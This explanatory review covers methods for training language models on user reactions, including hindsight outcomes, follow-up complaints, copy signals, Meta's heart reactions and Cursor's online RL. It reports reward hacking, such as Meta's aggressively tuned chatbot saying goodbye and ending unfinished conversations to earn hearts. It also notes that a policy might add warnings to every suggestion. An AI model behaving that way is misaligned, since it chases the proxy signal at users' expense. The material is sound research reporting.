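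Delayed sampling would reduce this bias. The developer would pick conversations at random and contact those users after a set interval, perhaps offering payment for a reply. Some users still wouldn't respond, so the developer would also have to pursue some of them to see whether their trips went differently. Users seem able to report what they did with advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. According to Sharma and colleagues, that experiment found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being, which an immediate rating couldn't have revealed.

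To ask later, the developer must also keep the conversation and a way to reach the user. Sharma and colleagues studied trends over a year using only rated conversations, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a limited period. A simulation avoids these problems by giving every conversation an outcome, but the developer can't learn from it how real users who gave no feedback fared.

Outcomes also depend on things other than the advice, such as weather, illness and airlines. Suppose good hotel advice leads to a good trip 80% of the time and poor advice does so 60% of the time. If both kinds are equally common, knowing how one trip went gives only about 0.03 bits of information about which kind the user received. That is about a tenth of the estimate for one of InstructGPT's comparisons, although that estimate is for information about labellers' preferences rather than about what worked.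 Hindsight feedback can therefore have very low bandwidth even when it measures the right thing.

Developers can overcome some of this noise by randomly giving users one of two versions of the advice. If the versions had success rates of 80% and 60%, developers would need about 80 reports per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 70% and 65%, they would need nearly 1,400 per version. They would learn which version worked better on average, but not whether the advice caused a particular user's bad trip. A simulation can send the same imaginary mother and daughter to both hotels in the same weather, which nobody can do in reality. But if its assumptions about causes are wrong, the comparison will be wrong too, and running it more times won't fix that.

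Knowing the outcome can distort a judgement as well as inform it. After an event, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. They also tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the person who made it couldn't have foreseen that result. If the flat hotel's lift broke down on the morning the Lisbon user arrived, she might blame the model for a sound recommendation. Over many users, such bad luck should mostly average out, but a general tendency to blame the model for rare disasters would not, and a policy trained on those judgements might add warnings to every suggestion.

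Developers could ask about facts, such as whether her mother reached the room, before asking whether the advice was good. With simulation, they could show the judge several possible outcomes of the same recommendation, so that one unlucky result doesn't determine the rating. Neither approach helps much if the person misreads the facts. For example, if a chatbot has persuaded someone that she was right in a quarrel, she may take her friend's silence as further proof.

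Waiting also slows learning. A report on a short holiday could still arrive before the next round of training, but the results of a career change may take years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. Simulation avoids this wait. Liang and colleagues report that generating a full set of training comparisons took more than two days, with four graphics processors running the judge.

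Simulating outcomes avoids the wait but gives the simulator no new knowledge of the world. Developers could check the simulator through delayed sampling, asking a few hundred users what happened and comparing their answers with the outcomes simulated for the same conversations. They could then correct the simulator where the two differed and still use it for most of the training data. Liang and colleagues didn't compare their simulated outcomes with what later happened to real customers, so the size of the correction needed outside an invented shop is unknown.

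## Learning from what users write next

Few people report back after a trip, but many react to a reply in their next message. If the model recommends the hillside guesthouse, the Lisbon user may answer "I need somewhere without stairs". She writes this to get a better recommendation, but it also shows why the first one failed. Conversation logs contain many such messages. To train on them, developers first have to work out which messages are reactions to the previous reply and what each reaction means. Reactions can also be polite or mistaken, and some users don't react at all.

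### Kinds of reaction and how common they are

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts follow-up messages using a scheme from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024). The scheme has one category for approval and four for dissatisfaction.

| Category | What the Lisbon user might write |
|---|---|
| Positive feedback | "Perfect, that's just what we need" |
| Rephrasing | "Which hotels in Lisbon have step-free access?" |
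| Pointing out a mistake | "That's wrong" |
| Pointing out a mistake and correcting it | "That street is steep. Look near the river" |
| Asking for clarification | "How many steps are there up to the door?" |

A message that only moves on to something else, such as a request for restaurants, counts as no feedback. The boundaries aren't sharp, since the question about steps could mean that the reply left out something important or just that the user is interested in the hotel. Liu and colleagues call all these reactions implicit feedback, even though "That's wrong" evaluates the reply directly and a rephrased question only suggests that the reply fell short.

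The researchers took about a hundred conversations and labelled every user message after the first in each. Some of the conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a website where people test chatbots against each other. The rest came from WildChat, whose users got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their conversations.

| User messages containing feedback | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
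| Second message | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third message | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth message | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth and later messages | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of this feedback was negative, and praise was rare. The percentages would be much lower in a random sample of conversations, because the 2024 study had picked the LMSYS conversations for containing feedback, and each WildChat conversation had at least two user messages. Satisfied users may also stop writing, which would mean that most long conversations are ones that went badly.

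*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 labelled 12% of the 88,920 conversations in WildFeedback, a dataset built from WildChat, as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users are willing to rank replies or press feedback buttons.

### Recognising a reaction

To check the labels, two members of Liu's team independently labelled about 54 conversations. They agreed well on whether a message contained feedback (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and less well on which of the six labels applied (0.60). A few messages fitted two categories, such as one that praised an answer and then asked the model to continue from step 17.

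GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did much worse. It recognised 69% of the reactions in short excerpts that each ended with one. In whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Its yes-or-no labels were right 42% of the time, while labelling every message as feedback would have been right about 83% of the time on the same conversations. Newer models may do better.

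Even when praise is correctly identified, rewarding every praised reply would reinforce some answers the model should not have given. Liu and colleagues compared samples of prompts from both logs and found that prompts whose replies earned praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users had praised the model for answering requests it should have refused, to encourage it to go further. Refusals explain little of the dissatisfaction, since they made up fewer than 3% of replies whether or not users complained.

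A complaint may also reflect only one person's preference. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That doesn't make the first recipe a bad answer for everyone else. They used Gemini 3 Flash to identify which complaints in real conversations would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it accepted 47.9% of them. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86%.

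### Retraining on approval

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of these difficulties by studying a game. A person sees ten abstract shapes, three to five of them marked as targets, and describes the targets in writing. The model sees the same shapes in a different order and has to select exactly the targets within 20 turns. It could choose any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so players usually describe the targets a few at a time, and their messages often show what they thought of the model's last selection.

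After each round of games, their method, ReSpect, uses a copy of the original model to label the player's reaction to each selection as positive, neutral or negative. The copy is given the selection and what the player wrote afterwards, but not the targets. This reduces the player's message to at most 1.6 bits, or one bit in a version without the neutral label. The researchers then retrain the playing model on all the rounds so far and put it back into the game.

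Chen and colleagues argue that approval and frustration take a limited range of forms, so a model can recognise them even when it is bad at the task. Their results support this. The model, IDEFICS2-8B, won only 31% of its games at first, but human checkers judged more than 90% of the reactions it labelled positive to be positive or neutral.

The researchers compared six versions over three rounds and continued the best one for three more. The best version imitated selections that had earned a positive reaction and ignored the rest. By the sixth round it won 82% of its games and needed 6.7 turns on average, down from 8.9. To check whether players had become better at instructing a model, the researchers tested the original model again in the last round. It won 33% of its games, so the improvement came from training.

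Versions of ReSpect that also learned from negative reactions did worse. Chen and colleagues point out that a negative reaction makes one selection less likely without showing which of the many others is right. Users who complain to a chatbot often say what would have been better, but ReSpect's labels don't include this.

The game also made reactions unusually reliable. Players could see the targets, so they knew at once whether a selection was right, and they had to correct the model to finish. ReSpect can't use the last selection in a game, because no message follows it. In ordinary conversations, it would also be unable to use the final reply, including when the reply was so good that the user needed nothing more or so bad that she gave up.

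### Turning complaints into preference pairs

DRIFT, a method by Wang and colleagues, learns mainly from users' dissatisfaction. It uses the reply that drew a complaint as the rejected reply in a preference pair. The current policy writes the preferred reply after reading the whole conversation, including the complaint and an instruction to improve. In the Lisbon example, the reply recommending the guesthouse would be rejected in favor of one recommending somewhere near the river. The researchers train the policy on these pairs with DPO, then have the improved policy write new preferred replies and train again.

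When a method generates both replies from the current model, they tend to become more alike as the model improves, and the pair then provides little training signal. DRIFT avoids this by always using a real failure as the losing reply. However, it assumes the new reply is better, because it has no reward model or human check.

Training begins with a warm-up on 491 conversations in which a dissatisfied user became satisfied after a revision. The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen2.5 after this warm-up and after two rounds of DRIFT on all the available complaints. WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users, and AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's replies with those of a reference model.

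| Model and stage | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| 7B, after the warm-up | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| 7B, after DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |
| 14B, before training | 55.1 | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| 14B, after the warm-up | 54.9 | 40.3% | 45.8% |
| 14B, after DRIFT | 58.3 | 45.3% | 44.9% |

On WildBench, nearly all of the gain came from DRIFT itself. On AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length removes much of the apparent gain, and most of the rest came from the 491 warm-up pairs. Language models graded the replies on both benchmarks.

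Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse with SPIN, which treats replies that satisfied users as preferred and the policy's own replies as rejected. With about 4,000 examples, SPIN lowered the 7B model's WildBench score to 37.9, while DRIFT raised it to 51.1 with the same number. The logged replies came from old versions of ChatGPT, so SPIN may have taught the policy to prefer weaker text. Part of the difference may therefore come from the age of the replies and not from any advantage of learning from complaints over learning from thanks.

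RLHI (Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction), which Jin, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses complaints in a similar way. A model uses the user's follow-up to rewrite the unsatisfactory reply, and training favours the rewrite over the original. A second version scores replies with a reward model that takes the user's earlier conversations into account.

### What the model would have written in hindsight

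In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train on users' follow-up messages without labelling them or writing new replies. They compute how likely the model would have been to write the same reply if it had already seen the user's next message. This hindsight covers only that message, not how the advice worked out.

Let x be the conversation up to the reply, y the reply and o the message that follows it. The policy calculates the probability of each token y_i twice. The second time, the prompt also contains o, introduced as "a future user message", and an instruction to use it as a guide. The signal for that token is

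A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y before i) − log π(y_i | x, y before i).

Training makes tokens with positive values more probable and tokens with negative values less probable. On average, this moves the policy towards the probabilities it would assign with o in its context. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method self-distillation because the model serves as its own teacher.

In one of their examples, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user objects that she had asked for YES or NO only. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

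| Token | Probability at first | Probability after seeing the objection | Signal A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| is | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| wet | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The comma accounts for most of the negative signal, because the model should have ended its reply there. The words after it contribute little, since a model that has already written "YES, water" will probably finish the sentence even with the objection in its context. "YES" was a suitable answer, so its signal is slightly positive. The signals add up to −3.31, which means the model would have been about 27 times less likely to write this reply with the objection in its context.

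The wording of the second prompt matters because it leads the model to treat the user's message as advice on how to answer. If the model instead guessed which reply had come before the objection, a wordy answer would become more likely, because wordy answers provoke such objections.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 50,000 follow-ups from 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on the same number of conversations picked at random from WildChat.

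| Qwen3-8B's score on | Before | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they are larger when the conversations contain more feedback. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged replies directly made its AlpacaEval 2 score drop to 18.9, so the improvement doesn't come from copying them.

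The method needs no separate step to filter out irrelevant messages. In one example, a user asked for an email and then asked what 27 times 4 was, and the signals for the email stayed close to zero. In another, the user asked for a more formal version of a draft, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative signals. If the same policy serves everyone, that second update could make emails more formal for people who like them casual.

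### When the content of a complaint doesn't help

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful beyond the fact that the user complained. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests that had led to complaints. In one condition they gave it only the original request, and in another they added the original reply and the complaint. For comparison, they had it write new replies to randomly chosen requests. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 of these replies per condition.

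The table gives the results for WildChat requests. MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-part questions, and the researchers used 500 of the longer, more complex WildBench requests. GPT-4 graded the answers to both with the same instructions.

| Replies used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
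| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint's content improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the complex ones. With requests from LMSYS, using it improved MT-Bench scores only for Vicuna and again lowered both models' WildBench scores. Much of the overall improvement, especially for Mistral, came from imitating a stronger model.

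Unclear requests are one possible explanation. If the Lisbon user first asks only where to stay and mentions the stairs later, the new reply will recommend step-free hotels. Training then pairs that reply with her original request, which didn't include the stairs. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to guess at unstated wishes. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could hurt performance on WildBench, where users already spell out what they want.

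DRIFT also generates its new replies with the complaint in the model's context, yet models trained with it improved on WildBench. Unlike the method in this test, DRIFT started from stronger models, used their own replies instead of another model's, and trained on the contrast between the new and failed replies. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer another explanation, that language models are bad at recognising the improvements that feedback brings. They started with good answers to 500 difficult requests, mainly in maths, programming and logic. Gemini 3 Flash planted an error in each answer in four different ways, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a vital condition in a database command, which gave 2,000 faulty answers. Two models then tried to improve each faulty answer, once without help and once with simulated user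 feedback on how to fix the error. The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 real complaints.

| Share of replies that fixed the problem | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

More detailed feedback helped more. On a smaller set of planted errors, Qwen3-8B fixed 49% without feedback, 60% when the message said only that something was wrong, 66% when it described the problem and 81% when it gave the solution.

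The researchers then took the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better version or declare a tie. For Gemini 3 Flash's answers, it chose the fixed version in 55% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real complaints. For Qwen3-8B's answers, the figures were 81% and 54%. The versions written without feedback had more stylistic changes, which the judge may have favored.

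The "signal that LLMs can not detect" in the title is therefore the improvement in the new reply, not the user's message. When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time. But it struggled when the two replies also differed in many other ways, as real replies usually do.

A judge also seems more likely to miss errors that it couldn't have fixed alone. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen3-8B's answers correctly 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, and 72% of the time when it had needed the feedback. If this pattern holds, developers who use a model to select training data will tend to lose the corrections that contain something new to that model.

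The evidence is weaker for real complaints than for planted errors. A language model that had been told what the feedback asked for judged whether each problem was fixed. Its judgments agreed closely with a person's on planted errors (kappa 0.81) but not on real complaints (0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any model on the corrected answers. Their explanation fits an earlier test by Liu and colleagues, in which a reward model given only the original request usually scored the replies written without the complaint higher. The explanation doesn't fully account for the training results, because complaints helped on MT-Bench and hurt on WildBench under the same GPT-4 judge.

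### Politeness, silence and results nobody can see

A user's reaction to a reply may also be mistaken. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies how much damage this can do when a model keeps learning from its users without supervision. A small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, worked on 30 shopping tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Every run lasted at least two weeks, and some lasted a year.

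Before training, the model scored about 13 out of 100 on a set of test purchases. When the judge used the shop's own record of success, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts after reading the user's reaction, the average score across the five runs that lasted a year peaked at 52 around the sixth day, was back to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

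Kongsilp then trained a separate model to rate the user's reactions. Its input included the request and what the user did and wrote next, but not the purchase. The rating model didn't change during a run, so the shopping model couldn't alter the standard by which it was judged. One version of the rating model failed badly when the simulated users became polite. In one case the shopping model had bought nothing, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The rating model gave this the highest rating. In three of the five runs, the shopping model almost stopped buying anything after learning from such messages on the first night.

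The next version of the reader first checks whether the message is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm and thanks for trying don't count as clear verdicts, so the shopping model learns nothing from them. On recorded reactions, this version mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for approval, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. But it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%.

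Four of the five runs with the new reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the runs that used the true outcome. The fifth had collapsed after a single polite farewell on the first night. The other four also declined, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of the attempts they learned from were real successes. They accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 in the runs with the true outcome. Too few accepted attempts may be the cause, but in another experiment a model with even fewer kept its gains for two weeks. Kongsilp proposes testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two accepted attempts a day.

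Across 97 two-week runs, the model ended with a lower score when more of its lessons came from failed attempts (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces little except failures. The first night gives a fairer comparison, since all the runs began at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used one of the separate readers, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or below.

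The shoppers in these experiments always knew whether a purchase was right. Kongsilp then used τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test that stores the result in a database the customer can't see. Customers often sincerely thanked the agent after it had used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. The reader classified these replies correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The share of test tasks completed by a larger version of the model (1.7 billion parameters) fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

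Customers' thanks were a more misleading sign of success in airline tasks than in retail tasks. In conversations recorded before this training, the reader found approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. For airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures. If one task in five succeeds, about 68% of approving messages in retail would follow a success, compared with about 5% for airlines. Reading the messages more accurately can't correct this, because the customers themselves don't know whether the task succeeded.

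The 1.7-billion-parameter model's overall score on τ²-bench also fell, from 23% to 13%, when it learned only from true successes. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks. The model improved at airline tasks and got worse at telephone support, which it never practised.

All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the polite shoppers himself. He added "thanks for trying" replies to the new reader's training after seeing the earlier reader fail on them. The shopping model mostly learned one simple skill, completing the purchase. It bought something in 19% of the test tasks at the start and in 99% after two weeks of learning from the true outcome, but its choices matched the requests no better. The experiments show how a few misread thank-yous can ruin a small model, but not how often this would happen with real users or larger models.

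### Keeping one user's reactions for that user

Developers can use a person's reactions to train a model for that person alone instead of a policy shared by all users. The person who wanted a vegan recipe may want the next one to be vegan too, even if other users don't. Kleine Buening and colleagues also used their method this way, training a copy of Qwen3-4B on the messages of one simulated user who liked short, casual summaries. Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the summaries. After 50 interactions, it judged the copy's summaries better than the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 interactions, the copy soon adapted.

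Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, personalise a model without changing its weights at all. As a model writes, each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. UPSHIFT records this list for the first reply in a conversation and for a later reply that takes the user's follow-ups into account. It then averages the difference over the user's S conversations:

v = (1/S) · Σ (h_later − h_first).

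When the same user asks something new, the program adds a small multiple of v to the model's internal state as the model writes. The averaging should cancel out changes specific to one topic, such as replacing a guesthouse with a hotel, and keep what the user repeatedly asks for, such as shorter answers.

The researchers tested this on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each user had 60 conversations with the model. Another language model, given that user's profile, then compared replies on new topics. Steering raised the rating of Qwen3-8B from 1364 to 1605 on the Elo scale used in chess, and that of Qwen3-32B from 1342 to 1592. Each gain corresponds to the steered model winning about 80% of direct comparisons with the unsteered one.

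Only part of this gain seems to come from personalization. For five of the users, the researchers also steered the model with other people's vectors. The user's own vector did better in every test, but by at most 72 points for the smaller model and 105 for the larger one. Much of the improvement over the unsteered model may therefore come from changes that would suit most of these users, although the two sets of ratings may not be strictly comparable. The profiles described people's careers, not the kind of answers they like, so the simulated users and the judge had to infer those preferences from the same information.

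A single vector can't represent a preference that depends on the situation, such as brief answers about trains and detailed ones about medicines. It works only with the model it came from and requires access to that model's internal state, so people who use a model through a closed service can't apply it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may also strengthen a preference for flattery or unjustified confidence if a user keeps asking for them in follow-ups.

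## Using clicks, mouse movements and gaze

A user who doesn't write back may still react to a reply. If the model recommends the flat hotel near the river, the Lisbon user might copy its address into a message to her mother, press a heart, or just close the window. A program can record all of this, along with how far she scrolled, where her mouse went and, if she allows it, where on the screen she looked. Recording most of this takes none of her time. But people copy text for their own purposes, so a developer has to infer what the copying shows about the reply, and inaction is even harder to interpret.

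### Few people press the buttons

Thumbs buttons and emoji reactions take only a tap or two, yet most replies get neither. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) repeats the DRIFT paper's estimate that 1% to 3% of users give feedback, which that paper took from another source. In Meta's chatbot, users can hold a finger on a message and choose an emoji. Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. At that rate, someone who gets 20 replies a day would give a heart about once every 50 days. These figures are compatible with the survey in which 76% of ChatGPT users had used the thumbs buttons, because that survey asked whether people had ever done so.

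Chang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for feedback make users less satisfied. Search engines and recommender systems avoid this problem by learning from clicks, but chatbot replies contain few links. The nearest equivalents to clicks are copying or sharing a reply and accepting suggested code.

### Liked but not copied

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

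Y = Y* × T.

Y* is 1 if the user liked the reply and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if she can act on her opinion and 0 otherwise. She copies the reply (Y = 1) only if both are 1.

Suppose users like 600 of 1,000 replies, and T is 1 for a tenth of all replies, whether or not users liked them.

| | Would act (T = 1) | Wouldn't act (T = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 60, copied | 540, not copied |
| Disliked | 40, not copied | 360, not copied |

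The log contains 60 copied replies and 940 uncopied ones. A developer who labels every uncopied reply as disliked will be wrong about 540 of the 940, or 57%. The error rate would be the same with a larger log.

The chance that users act on a reply they like also varies between kinds of reply. People copy facts into documents but rarely copy a friendly chat, even one they enjoyed. Suppose half of the 1,000 replies were factual answers and half were chat, and users liked 300 of each but copied 54 of the factual answers and only six of the chat replies. A reward model trained to predict copying would score the factual answers nine times as high (10.8% against 1.2%). A policy trained on those scores could learn to make its replies look like text that people copy, although it can't change what people ask.

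Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model. One estimates p, the probability that the user liked the reply, and the other estimates t, the probability that she would act. The probability that she liked a reply she didn't copy is then

w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

With p = 0.6 and t = 0.1, w is 0.54/0.94, or 0.57. Training therefore counts each uncopied reply as 57% liked and 43% disliked, and each copied reply as fully liked. In the example, 60 copied replies plus 57% of the other 940 come to 600, the correct total. The second network learns in the same way from the estimated probability that the user would have acted. The program then recalculates the weights and repeats the process.

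Wang and colleagues prove that this loss equals, on average, the loss with the true labels, provided the estimated probabilities are correct. Copying records can't establish those probabilities, because they determine only the product pt. If users had liked 10% of replies and copied 60% of those, the log would also show 60 copies in 1,000. The formula would then give each uncopied reply a weight of 0.04, which brings the estimated number of liked replies to only 100. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs other evidence, for example from asking a sample of users whether they liked replies they hadn't copied.

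The researchers tested ImplicitRM on simulated copying. They took three public datasets with a score for each reply and counted replies on one side of the median score as liked. The scores measured helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality as judged by GPT-4 in UltraFeedback, and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They then hid some of the positive labels and used R² to measure how well each method recovered the true labels in a separate test set, where 1 would mean perfect recovery.

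| R² on true labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every uncopied reply counted as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Existing methods also achieved most of the gain over the simple approach. Both parts of ImplicitRM contributed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell to 0.68 when the researchers ruled out liked but uncopied replies, and to 0.65 when they stopped the second network from learning. The correction mattered most when copying was rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM led the simple approach by about 0.65 when users acted on 10% of the replies they liked, but by only 0.10 when they acted on 90%.

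The researchers also used the reward models to train policies. A 7-billion-parameter model responded safely to 84% of the harmful requests in HarmBench after training with the simple approach, 91% with the best rival and 93% with ImplicitRM, as judged by another language model.

The user actions in these tests were simulated. The chance of an action depended only on whether the reply was liked, so the tests left out the difference between factual answers and chat that motivated the method. ImplicitRM also treats every copy as approval, but the Lisbon user might copy the guesthouse's address to check on a map how steep the street is. Several of the researchers work for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social-media company that supplied the computing power.

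### Meta's training on hearts

Meta has trained a chatbot on reactions from the public. Han and colleagues work for Meta and tested the method on the company's own product, so all the results below are self-reported.

They chose the heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction, partly because it predicted whether new users would come back. Users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for first-day usage, but people who already like a product may both give more hearts and return more often. Returning also doesn't show that the chatbot benefited the user.

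The researchers trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. They used a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, and labelled every reply without a heart as 0. ImplicitRM was designed to replace this simple approach. Hearts were most common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people treated the chatbot as a companion.

The reward model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. The two replies usually came from different conversations, so its scores may partly reflect the kind of conversation. In a more useful test, the model's average scores for ten earlier chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta released each one to some of its users.

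Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but gave different weights to predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
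| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The moderate version's 9.7% gain has a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although many came from the same people. The aggressive version's 28% gain is much more certain.

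The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because the helpfulness model was trained on comparisons and its zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 translates to a prediction that people would prefer a typical baseline reply about 56% of the time.

Giving hearts more weight made the chatbot's tone more cheerful, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The added weight also led to reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The aggressive version began to end conversations that users hadn't finished. When one user typed gibberish several times, it repeatedly said goodbye.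 Han and colleagues report visible hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate one also said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

This is partly a problem of credit assignment. The Lisbon user may be grateful for the hotel but press the heart under the last message, which only wishes her a pleasant trip. The reward model can see up to ten earlier turns, but training assigns the reward to the farewell. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. That should discourage pointless goodbyes, but it wouldn't assign the credit to the hotel recommendation.

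Their reward model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. They concluded that it would probably only help improve tone and style.

### Accepted and rejected code at Cursor

A code editor can collect clearer negative feedback. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. If she doesn't, the editor has still recorded that she had the chance. According to Cursor's own account, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

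The reward has to discourage bad suggestions without discouraging all suggestions. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when it is more than 25% likely to be accepted. By choosing these numbers, the developers decide that one accepted suggestion is worth three unwanted interruptions. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of moving elsewhere in the code.

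The training calculation is valid only for actions taken by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep giving users new versions. Releasing one and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas the usual process for preference data takes weeks. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people typed about as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

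Someone can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. For Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands, Cursor also tracks whether edits stay in the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it, as often as every five hours. In a randomised comparison, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. This account is also self-reported and gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The new version was 10.3% faster too, which could itself have reduced complaints.

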